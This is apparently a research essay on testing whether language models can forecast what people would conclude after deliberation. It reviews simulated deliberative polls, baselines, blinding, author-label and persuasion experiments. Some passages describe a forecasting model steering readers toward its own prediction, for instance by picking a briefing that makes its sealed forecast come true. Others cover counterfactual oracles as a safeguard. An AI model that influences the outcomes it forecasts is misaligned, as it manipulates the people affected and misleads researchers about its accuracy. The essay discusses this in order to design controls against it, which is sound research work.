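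A model that records its forecast before writing the briefing can still write the briefing to move readers towards that forecast, or stress the arguments that led to it. The time-stamp would prove only that the forecast came first, so researchers still have to score the forecast against the comparison group.

### Forecasts the model has to beat

A small prediction error is little evidence of insight if a baseline forecast made without any would have been as accurate. The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which repeats the result of a survey taken before the briefing.

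To compare the model fairly with the no-change forecast, the model should be given that first survey too. Otherwise it has to predict both where people start and how their views will change, while the no-change forecast already includes the starting point. The no-change forecast has a further advantage when the same people answer both surveys. If the sample happens to contain too many supporters at the start, it will probably still have too many at the end, and the no-change forecast will include that same sampling error.

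Opinions can be very stable when nothing intervenes. The Baltimore survey asked 44 questions in both years, and the order of average answers in 2025 predicted the order in 2026 with a rank correlation of 0.98. The model's correlation of 0.71 was for questions with no result from the previous year. A briefing should make opinions somewhat less stable, but when researchers can survey people beforehand, those earlier answers are a strong baseline that a model has to improve on.

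A more ambitious rival is a statistical estimate of informed opinion. Researchers take an ordinary survey that also tests political knowledge and fit a regression relating opinions to knowledge separately for different kinds of people. They then calculate what the survey results would be if everyone shared the opinions of the best-informed people like them.

Suppose half a town rents and half owns. Among renters, 40% of the poorly informed and 60% of the well informed support a proposal, and a fifth of renters are well informed. Among owners, the figures are 50% and 40%, and half are well informed. Current support is 44% among renters and 45% among owners, or 44.5% overall. If everyone were well informed, estimated support would be 60% among renters and 40% among owners, or 50% overall.

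Such an estimate cannot influence anyone's views, because it comes from answers people have already given and produces no text for participants to read. If it predicts considered endorsement as well as the model does, there is little reason to use a forecaster that could also influence the result. However, well-informed renters may differ from other renters in ways the survey did not record, such as their interest in politics, and the effects of those differences would be counted in the regression as effects of knowledge.

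Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared these estimates with the results of deliberative polling for the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' preferences in a range of prominent policy areas, but these effects tended to cancel out across respondents.

This cancelling makes the no-change forecast more accurate. If 15% of people switch from opposing a proposal to supporting it and 13% switch the other way, support rises by only 2 points even though 28% have changed their minds. Researchers testing whether a model captures the effects of reflection should therefore also have it predict how many people will switch in each direction, or how particular groups will move.

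### The Shin-Kori poll and its simulation

The overall result of the 2017 Shin-Kori poll was extremely stable. Before panel members received any information, 57.0% of those who took a side wanted to resume building the reactors. That share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after the three-day session. Jang and colleagues ran their simulated citizens through the same stages. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who took a side.

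| | Before information | After summaries | After debate | After monologue | After debate, fictional plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 |
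| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 43.2 |

Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points at the start, each model correctly identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But the models' levels of support were far off, and so were the changes in those levels. The summaries reduced support for resuming in five of the six models, while the real panel's support rose slightly.

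In the sealed-monologue control, each simulated citizen spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier statements. Removing the other speakers changed the final result by less than 9 points in every model, and by less than 3 in four of them. The difference should have been large if debate changes views through the exchange of arguments. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from the model generating more text on the subject, so it is poor evidence about what discussion does to people.

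In another version, Jang and colleagues told each simulated citizen how the real respondent had answered the first survey. The final results came closer to the panel's, mostly because the simulated citizens took the side they were given. The researchers had in effect given the models part of the no-change forecast.

The poll was famous enough for its result to be in the training data. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To check whether this knowledge had distorted the simulation, the researchers repeated it with a fictional plant name. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. Those three had been more favourable to resuming under the real name, perhaps because the known outcome influenced their answers, although the real name has other associations too. A model might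 also still recognise the case under a fictional name, because the simulation described a Korean panel and two half-built reactors.

A forecast of no change from the first survey would have missed the final result by 2.2 points. The best model missed by 10.1 points, and the six models' average squared error was about 70 times that of the no-change forecast. However, this is only one question, and overall opinion on it barely moved among people with a view.

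The comparison also depends on leaving out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. With them included, support for resuming rose from about 37% to about 57%, and a no-change forecast would have been wrong by more than 20 points. The researchers compared each model's final split between resume, halt and undecided with the panel's, using total variation distance, the share of people who would have to change category to make the two match. After the debates, the models were off by 13 to 29 points, so all six beat the no-change forecast, which would have been off by 32.5.

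A slightly more refined rule, which assumes that undecided people will split in the same proportions as everyone else, would have been off by less than 4 points. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have concluded that either the models or the no-change forecast did better.

### America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested five models against a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered American voters. Each model played voters with the same demographic profiles as the participants, answering questions before and after reading a balanced briefing. GPT-5.1 played all 526 voters on 72 questions, and the other models did smaller versions of the test.

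The main comparison used five questions about the other party's supporters, such as whether they think clearly. The real voters became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B got the direction right but moved too far, by 1.04, 1.36 and 1.42 points. The no-change forecast, with an error of 0.21, would have been more accurate than all five models. DeepSeek V3 came closest to it because its simulated voters hardly changed.

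Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Simulated hostility then fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so a large shift can appear without any relevant information. Anyone who uses a simulation to predict the effect of a briefing should run this kind of control and subtract the result. Subtracting it here would leave a rise of 1.25 points for GPT-5.1 and a fall of 0.61 for Gemini.

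The failure is narrower than these figures suggest. On policy questions, which matter more for forecasting support for proposals, GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from the voters on only 12 of 47. The real voters had also discussed the issues in moderated groups and heard competing experts, while the simulated ones only read about them. An overshoot is easier to correct than a reversal, because researchers can estimate its usual size from earlier polls and shrink new forecasts to match, provided they choose the correction before sealing the forecasts.

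### Asking for a forecast instead of simulating people

Both studies tested simulation. In a direct forecast, the model instead gets a description of the population, the question and the briefing, and predicts what share of people will endorse the proposal, without simulating individuals. Researchers should score the two methods separately, since a model may be good at only one of them.

A simulation can misjudge people's starting opinions, their response to the text, or the effect of discussion. Simulated people are also too alike. In another part of their study, Jang and colleagues found that two GPT-6-sol characters of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

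*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared the methods on existing surveys, using a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical. On a large American survey, asking directly for the distribution of answers gave much lower mismatch (0.011 to 0.023) than asking for one simulated answer at a time (0.056 to 0.090). These were present opinions rather than considered ones.

Direct forecasts of experiments also did well fairly early. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model did worse, and its predictions of the effects in four experiments were on average 13 times too large. However,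 a language model also simulated the subjects of those experiments, so the result is weak evidence about how well models forecast people.

Known outcomes are more likely to contaminate direct forecasts. If researchers had asked the six models directly which side won at Shin-Kori, all six would have scored perfectly by recalling the answer. Tests of direct forecasts therefore need results that the models cannot have seen.

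### Outcomes that cannot be in the training data

The simulation closest to group deliberation does not meet this condition. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play small groups discussing foreign-policy decisions. The effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. But the human experiments were published in 2022, so GPT-4o may have been trained on text about them. They also found that discussion did little to reduce individuals' biases, so a forecaster who expected groups to react like individuals would probably have done well too.

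In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate responses to 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters, and the correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. Many of these experiments measured how a text changes people's answers, as a briefing experiment does.

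A correlation does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, though. In a commentary on the published version, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If a message raises support by 4 points and the forecast is 8, the error is 4 points, the same as for a forecast of no change. Forecasts that are always double the true effect therefore have a perfect correlation but the same squared error as forecasts of zero. Researchers can halve such forecasts in advance, but without that correction the 0.85 correlation does not show that the model would beat a forecast of no change.

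Vivalt's test is stronger on this point because it compares the models' squared error with that of a forecast of zero effect, which is equivalent to predicting no change. The models read the registered plans of trials, nearly all randomized, and forecast the effects directly. The results came out after each model's reported cutoff date. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. On a smaller set of questions where sampling noise could be subtracted, the model's error was 0.0145 and the zero forecast's was 0.038. GPT-5.1 also beat the zero forecast, by a smaller margin.

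This is good evidence that current models can predict how people will respond to something new, so the poor results of the simulated polls are only weak evidence of how accurate a direct forecast could be. However, the trials were economic, and none of these studies asked a current model directly for the result of a deliberative poll before it took place.

Relying on cutoff dates also requires a lot of checking, because results circulate in seminars and abstracts before publication. Vivalt searched for early disclosures and had the models report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the sample, but recognised some from papers she had excluded. A forecast sealed before anyone has collected the data needs no such search, though some of the questions may have been asked before. The Baltimore survey had asked ten of the 22 questions in 2024. On the other 12, the rank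 correlation was 0.80, so memory of old results does not explain the model's success.

The better models become at predicting how texts affect readers, the more carefully researchers have to keep the forecasting model away from the briefing. Bickley points out that the published version of the 70-experiment study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. A model that can rank texts by their effect on readers could draft ten briefings and choose the one most likely to make its sealed forecast come true.

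## Hiding the prediction and the author from participants and staff

A sealed forecast can still reach the people whose views it predicts if a moderator mentions it, a newspaper prints it, or the organisers decide that participants have a right to see it. Much of the evidence on how seeing a forecast affects people comes from dating and film websites, which showed users false predictions at random long before language models were used to forecast opinion.

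### What people do when they see the prediction

The dating site OkCupid calculates a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to a series of questions. Its co-founder Christian Rudder wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014) that these percentages were very good at predicting which users would exchange messages and contact details. But the staff could never rule out that the percentages worked only because the site told people they did.

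OkCupid told some pairs of users with a real match of 30% that they were a 90% match, and they sent more first messages. It then showed pairs with real matches of 30%, 60% and 90% one of those three numbers at random, according to Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users*. OkCupid measured how often a first message led to a conversation, which it defined as an exchange of four messages. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) gives the results for the extreme combinations of real and displayed match.

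| | Displayed as 30% | Displayed as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Real match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Real match 90% | 16% | 20% |

Displaying a 90% match instead of 30% raised the conversation rate by 7 points for bad matches and 4 points for good ones, an average of 5.5. A real match of 90% instead of 30% raised it by 6 points when the site displayed 30% and by 3 points when it displayed 90%, an average of 4.5. If the site displayed only real match percentages, as it normally does, OkCupid would see conversation rates of 10% for bad matches and 20% for good ones. It would credit its algorithm with the whole 10-point gap, although slightly more than half came from the display.

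Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", and the 17% and 16% figures support this. The algorithm still had some predictive value, because real matches did better whichever number people saw. In the radio interview *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), Rudder said the aim had been to compare the algorithm with a nonsense recommendation, and that it had "actually kind of worked".

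There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. A reader commenting on Wade (2014), in *Does homogamy matter*, objected that OkCupid had not published enough data to judge statistical significance, and that a difference of 3 or 4 points could well be noise. Another reader thought four messages was a very low bar for compatibility. A subtler problem is that the rates are per first message, and users sent more first messages when they saw a high match. Those who wrote to someone despite seeing a 30% match were probably unusually keen, which would make the display's effect look smaller than it was. In a briefing experiment, researchers can avoid this by counting everyone they assigned to a condition, including people who stopped reading.

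Wade found it interesting that the false scores worked, since users could read the full profiles and see that they had little in common. But users may not have read much of the profiles. In another of Rudder's experiments, hiding the profile text barely changed how people rated one another, and he estimated that the text accounts for less than 10% of the impression. People who have spent an hour on a briefing have more than a number to base their views on, so a displayed forecast may affect them less.

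OkCupid also had no comparison group without a score, so nobody can tell whether seeing 90% encouraged people or seeing 30% put them off.

Film ratings are closer to opinions. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, worked with MovieLens, a site that predicts how a user will rate a film. They randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest alone. Users' ratings moved toward the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Sami (2009) adds in the lecture notes *Explanations and Interface Variations* that such manipulation can partly sustain itself, since the site uses the shifted ratings for later predictions.

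Showing people even an accurate prediction can make the predictor look better than it is. When users of a film-rating site rated a film a second time, they were consistent with their first rating about 60% of the time, and more often if the site showed them an accurate prediction. Some of the variation in people's answers is inconsistency that no predictor could anticipate. Showing them the prediction reduces that inconsistency, which lowers the measured error even if nobody's opinion has changed.

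In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013), people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and their ratings still moved towards the displayed rating. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people having forgotten what they are rating, as users might have with a film they saw years ago. The third experiment examined the pattern within individuals. The effect was linear over the range of distortions tested, so a prediction twice as far off moved people about twice as far. This gives some support to treating the self-confirmation slope as a constant for displayed numbers, but not for persuasive text.

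The strength of the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. Showing people predictions from a forecaster with a good record should therefore bias them most. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later set of experiments by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical displays biased people less than numerical ones, but none of the designs removed the bias completely.

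All of these predictions were about the user's own tastes, whereas a forecast of endorsement is about a group. Learning that 70% of people like you will end up in favour adds pressure to conform, and some people may reasonably treat it as evidence about the proposal. The effect on policy views could be larger or smaller than in these studies. Hiding the number takes almost no effort, so researchers can do it without first finding out how large the effect is.

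### A predictor scored only when nobody reads its answer

AI safety researchers have proposed building the same precaution into how a predictor is rewarded. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that forecasts share prices. It predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week, enough people believe it that the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets full reward for accuracy. They describe a remedy, which they credit to Armstrong, called a counterfactual oracle. This system is rewarded for correctly predicting what would happen if no one read its answer.

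A developer could choose a tenth of the questions at random after the system has answered, keep those answers hidden until the outcomes are known, and score only those. The system cannot influence an outcome through an answer nobody has read. It could influence the outcomes of the other questions, but doing so would not improve its score.

The comparison group in a briefing experiment sees neither the model's forecast nor its briefing. A model scored against Y(h), the share of this group who endorse the proposal, therefore cannot improve its score by influencing them.

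In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (June 2026), Heitzig objected to asking such questions. People consult an oracle to read its answer, so the assumption that they never learn it is false from the moment they ask. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world".

Heitzig would rather ask the oracle what will happen once people have read its answer, but then several answers may be correct. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. An answer of 10% may scare them off and make 10% true, while an answer of 90% may bring in enough money to make 90% true. If the oracle chose between these answers, it would be deciding the startup's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice to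 make.

The objection is a good one for anyone who plans to publish forecasts. A government that announces what citizens would conclude after reflection, and then holds a referendum, needs to know how they will vote after hearing the announcement. The objection matters much less in a test of foresight, because the researchers create the conditions the forecast describes by keeping the predicted answer from the comparison group, and nobody has to act on the forecast before the results are in.

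The two worlds may also differ less than the startup example suggests. Suppose 60% of a group would endorse a proposal without seeing a forecast, and seeing one moves the group's endorsement rate 30% of the way towards the forecast. Displaying 80% would produce 66%. Displaying 60% would produce 60%, so a forecast that is accurate when hidden would remain accurate when published. This holds whenever a forecast's only effect is to pull people towards it, as in the television experiments. It fails if publication has other effects, such as making the losing side campaign harder. Anyone who intends to publish a forecast can add a group that sees the real one and measure how far its answers differ from those of people who did not.

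### Crossing the real author with the stated author

If 66% of the model's readers endorse a proposal and 50% of a human writer's readers do, some of the 16-point difference may come from the author named on the briefing rather than the text. Researchers can separate these effects by labeling each text as human-written for some readers and AI-written for others, which makes four groups. They can then measure the effect of the content by comparing the two texts under the same label, and the effect of the label by comparing responses to the same text under each label.

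In *Man vs. Machine*, Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024) at the International Food Policy Research Institute used this design to study blog posts about research. They took academic papers that already had a human-written blog post and used ChatGPT-4 to write a second post about each. The staff who produced the AI posts did not look at the human ones. The two versions had the same figures and layout, differed in length by fewer than 60 words, and did not carry the institute's branding.

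The 366 readers came from eleven countries, and about 80% had at least a master's degree. Each read one post. Half the statements above the posts attributed the posts to a team of local and international researchers. The other half said the team had used AI to generate the content, had reviewed and edited it, and took full responsibility for it. The regression estimates imply that the following shares of readers rated the overall quality as high or very high.

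| | Stated author: human | Stated author: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 70% | 60% |
| AI text | 54% | 65% |

Readers preferred texts with a true label, whether a human or an AI wrote them. The AI label lowered the rating of the human text by about 10 points and raised the rating of the AI text by about 11. Averaging over both texts would hide these effects because they nearly cancel out.

It isn't clear why they did so. Keenan and colleagues think readers penalise ambiguity about the author, and recommend that researchers disclose their use of AI. But every reader saw a statement about who had written the post, so there was little ambiguity in the ordinary sense. Perhaps some readers noticed that the style did not fit the stated author. The pattern could also be partly due to chance. With around 90 people per group, the 21-point gap between the label's two effects has a 95% interval of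 about 1 to 42 points. The pattern was similar for the average of twelve separate quality ratings, but not statistically significant. Neither the author nor the label had a detectable effect on whether readers intended to share the post or use the research, and the experiment did not measure opinions about policy.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for opinions in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had GPT-4o write four messages, each supporting one policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes or allowing drug imports. Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing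 about the author.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label reduced the rise by 1.04 points compared with the human label, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 2.89 to an increase of 0.80. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The label could therefore account for a shift of up to about 3 points, less than a third of the message's average effect. Among people who believed their label, the AI label reduced the rise by an estimated 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older readers were about 3 points more averse to the AI label.

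Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that any effect of the label would be easier to detect, which makes the null result fairly convincing. However, they tested labels only on AI text. If labels had opposite effects on human and AI texts, as in the blog experiment, they would have missed the effect on human texts.

By contrast, Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people a message that argued against their existing position on a policy. A supporter of vaccines, for instance, read the case against vaccination. Everyone on the same side of an issue read the same message, but some thought it came from an AI and others thought it came from a person. Those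 who thought it came from an AI were also more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile towards the other side. Tormala suggests that people expect a human opponent to be uninformed, biased and out to win, but see AI as more knowledgeable and not trying to persuade them.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much opinions changed on subjects that few people had thought about, while Lu and colleagues measured openness to arguments that people already rejected. People can also be willing to hear an argument without accepting it.

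A balanced briefing contains arguments against everyone's position, so Lu's result could matter even when the text favors neither side. Suppose 70% support a proposal at the start, and an AI label leads an extra 5% of each side to switch. The proposal loses 3.5 points and gains 1.5, so the label alone lowers support by 2 points. A model that predicted a narrower majority after reflection would then look slightly more accurate than it was.

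The simplest protection is to give every briefing the same description, such as a sentence stating that the organisers commissioned it for the event. This is true of every text, so it needs no deception. Researchers who deceive participants with false labels should correct them afterwards. Keenan and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues both told participants the true author at the end, and OkCupid sent its users the correct match percentages. One neutral description is enough to measure the effect of the content, so false labels are worth using only when the study is about the effect of the label.

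### Blinding the people who run the experiment

The human writer of the comparison briefing should not know the forecast. A writer who knows that the model predicts 70% may steer readers towards that figure out of respect for the model, or away from it to prove the model wrong. Suppose readers would reach 50% after reading a briefing by a writer who had not seen the forecast, but reach 60% when the writer has seen it. The foresight error falls from 20 points to 10, though the model has become no better at forecasting. Writers should not see the model's briefing either, because they may borrow its arguments or try to answer them.

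Moderators can pass on an expectation without stating it, as the teachers in Rosenthal and Jacobson's classroom experiment seem to have done with the pupils they thought promising. A moderator who expects a group to accept a proposal might give its supporters more time or interpret silence as agreement. Moderators will soon learn what the briefing says, since participants will quote from it, but they don't need to know who wrote it or what anyone predicted. If each moderator also leads some groups from every condition, one person's habits won't affect only one condition. The same precautions apply to the experts who answer questions and the staff who recruit participants or remind them to attend.

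Analysts can decide whom to exclude and how to treat incomplete surveys while the conditions are labelled only A and B and someone else keeps the key. The forecast should also be hidden from them, because an analyst who knows that the model predicted 70%, and sees 66% in group A and 50% in group B, can easily guess which group read the model's briefing. Blinding matters most for anyone who interprets written answers. They have to judge whether an answer like "I suppose so, if it really is that cheap" counts as endorsement, and a coder who hopes for a particular result can lean towards it without noticing.

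### Checking whether the blinding worked

Hiding the author's name leaves the style visible, so some readers will probably still recognise AI writing. In a study by Robb Willer and colleagues, participants read political messages without learning who had written them. They attributed the persuasiveness of the human messages to narrative and personal experience, and that of the AI messages to logical reasoning and clear presentation of facts.

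Researchers can ask participants to guess the author, with "not sure" as an option. A common summary from clinical trials is Bang's blinding index, after the biostatistician Heejung Bang:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all participants

The index runs from −1, if everyone guesses wrong, to 1, if everyone guesses right. Suppose that 300 people read the model's briefing, of whom 150 guess correctly, 90 guess incorrectly and 60 are unsure. The index is (150 − 90)/300, or 0.20. This result could arise if 60 people recognised the author, 180 guessed at random and were right half the time, and 60 admitted that they didn't know. The index would then equal the share of people who recognised the author. With 300 participants its standard error is about 0.05, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.10 to 0.30.

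In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, AI wrote all the messages. In the unlabelled group, 31% of readers guessed AI, 39% guessed a human and the rest were unsure, for an index of −0.08. Omitting the label evidently hid the author from most of these readers.

A single figure can mislead, though, because people have guessing habits. If readers tend to assume that any text is by a human, the index will be positive for the human briefing and negative for the AI briefing, even if nobody can tell the two apart. Researchers should therefore calculate the index for each briefing separately and add the results. With the same guessing habits as above, the human briefing would score 0.08 and the sum would be zero. If 60% of its readers had instead guessed a human and 15% AI, it would score 0.45 and the sum would be 0.37, which would mean that readers were identifying the authors from the style.

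A leak matters more when the label effect is larger. Suppose knowing the author changes a person's endorsement by 3 points, which is roughly the largest effect consistent with the average results of Gallegos and colleagues. If 20% of readers know the author, the bias is around 0.6 points, which is negligible compared with a 16-point difference between two briefings. If the label effect were as large as it was on the quality ratings of the blog posts, the bias would be about 2 points. Imperfect blinding is therefore acceptable in many experiments, and rewriting both briefings in a uniform style would be a mistake if it changed their arguments.

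Asking people to guess who wrote the text before they state their views draws their attention to the author, which blinding is meant to avoid. Asking afterwards lets their views affect the guess. Someone whom the text persuaded may decide that a human must have written it, just as a patient who recovers may decide that the pill was real. Asking afterwards is probably still better, because it does not affect the main measurement, and a follow-up question about the reason for the guess can show whether people relied on the text's style or on their own reaction to it.

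Researchers can check whether the forecast leaked by asking participants what result they think the model predicted. If people who read the model's briefing guess closer to the sealed forecast than the comparison group does, either someone told them the forecast or the briefing revealed it.

### Influence that people do not notice

Researchers cannot rely on people to say whether the briefing influenced them, although asking would be much simpler. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) show why in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote on their own. As the others typed, they received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

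In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people the other way by a similar amount. The assistants influenced the posts more than the survey answers. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good. This difference appeared from their first sentence onwards rather than growing gradually, which would have suggested that arguments were slowly convincing them.

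Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. But only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only about 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and about 20% of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their argument.

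People who shared the assistant's view accepted more of its suggestions, which may be why they reported more influence. If so, they were reporting how much they had used the assistant, not how far it had changed their minds. (The division into people who agreed and disagreed is rough, because the researchers asked about earlier opinions only at the end, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.)

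Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. It is therefore unlikely that most of the shift came from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Self-reports can also overstate influence. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, people who said that a chatbot had changed their views could not know what they would have thought after ten minutes of reflecting alone. Researchers need a randomly assigned control group to make that comparison, because a questionnaire cannot provide it. Asking participants whether a briefing was balanced can still give some warning of slant, provided researchers look separately at the people whose side it disfavours. Those people noticed the slant three times as often here.

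Nobody in this experiment saw a forecast, and the assistant never stated a position of its own. The suggested sentences still shifted opinions, and presumably would have done so whoever was named as the author. Blinding removes the effects of displayed predictions and author labels, but not the effect of the text itself.

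## Comparing the model's briefing with briefings written by people

To remove the effect of the model's briefing, researchers have to give people a different text. In the basic design, they randomly assign participants to three groups. One group reads the model's briefing, another reads a briefing written by people who have not seen the model's prediction, and the third reads something unrelated, such as an article about travel. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researchers score the model's sealed prediction, for example that 70% would endorse a proposal, against each group's answers.

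| Text | Endorse the proposal | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 35% | 35 points |
| Human briefing | 50% | 20 points |
| Model's briefing | 66% | 4 points |

Compared with the unrelated text, the human briefing raised support by 15 points and the model's briefing raised it by 31. The 16-point difference between the two briefings is the effect of who wrote the text, and gives a self-confirmation slope of 0.8, as in the earlier example.

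The group that read the unrelated text shows how much the human briefing changed support. The model correctly predicted that information would raise support, but its forecast was 20 points above the human group's result. If support was also 35% before anyone read anything, a forecast of no change would have been closer, missing by 15 points. If the third group had instead ended at 49%, the human briefing would have changed almost nothing, and the comparison would be poor evidence about what people would think after reflection. This group also captures the effects of news stories and of answering the same survey twice, which a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the briefing.

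### DeliberationBench

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using conversations instead of briefings and past deliberative polls instead of a human-briefed group. The 65 proposals came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three were *America in One Room* polls, on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. The fourth was a forum for Meta on how AI chatbots should behave. Each of the 4,088 participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and rated them again. In the discussion group, the models were instructed only not to reveal their name or maker.

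For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two changes were positively related for the *America in One Room* proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such relationship in the control group, which talked to the same models about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26). The control matters most for the chatbot proposals, since talking to a chatbot about anything might change people's views on how chatbots should behave.

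This is decent evidence that discussing a policy with a model tends to move people in the direction that deliberation does. The p-values don't measure how strong the tendency is, and noise in both sets of averages will have weakened the measured relationship. The contrast with the control group is also less clear than it looks, because that group was a third the size of the other. Its averages were about 1.7 times as noisy, so a relationship of the same strength would have been harder to detect.

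Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03 points, p = 0.71). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear. A simpler explanation is that only the people in the polls met their opponents.

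The data cannot settle this because the comparison with the polls was not randomized. The polls were held in other years with other people, who spent much longer on the issues, worked in groups and had access to experts. Any of these could explain a difference in results. The organisers of deliberative polls publish their briefings, so researchers could give them to a third group recruited in the same week as the other two. This would at least remove the differences in people and dates.

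DeliberationBench also compares two kinds of influence, without requiring models to predict the poll results. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the benchmark, because a model may sometimes have a better influence than a poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the poll's briefing lacked.

The six models hardly differed in their effects on opinion, although users' ratings of the conversations differed a lot. For example, users rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. Of twelve tests, one per topic, only the test on emissions targets found a significant difference between models, and that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so these tests could have missed moderate differences. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using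 a second company's model as the independent briefing writer. If current models lean the same way, the two briefings will agree, and the predictor's influence will look like accurate prediction.

### How persuasive models are next to people

Early studies found little difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied much more between studies than chance would explain, and many of the models were old, some as old as GPT-3.

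In most of the more recent experiments, models were more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people taking a quiz chatted with a partner who was trying to steer them to a particular answer. They gave that answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. The gap was wider for wrong answers (10 points) than for right ones (3 points).

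*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

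| Persuaders | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
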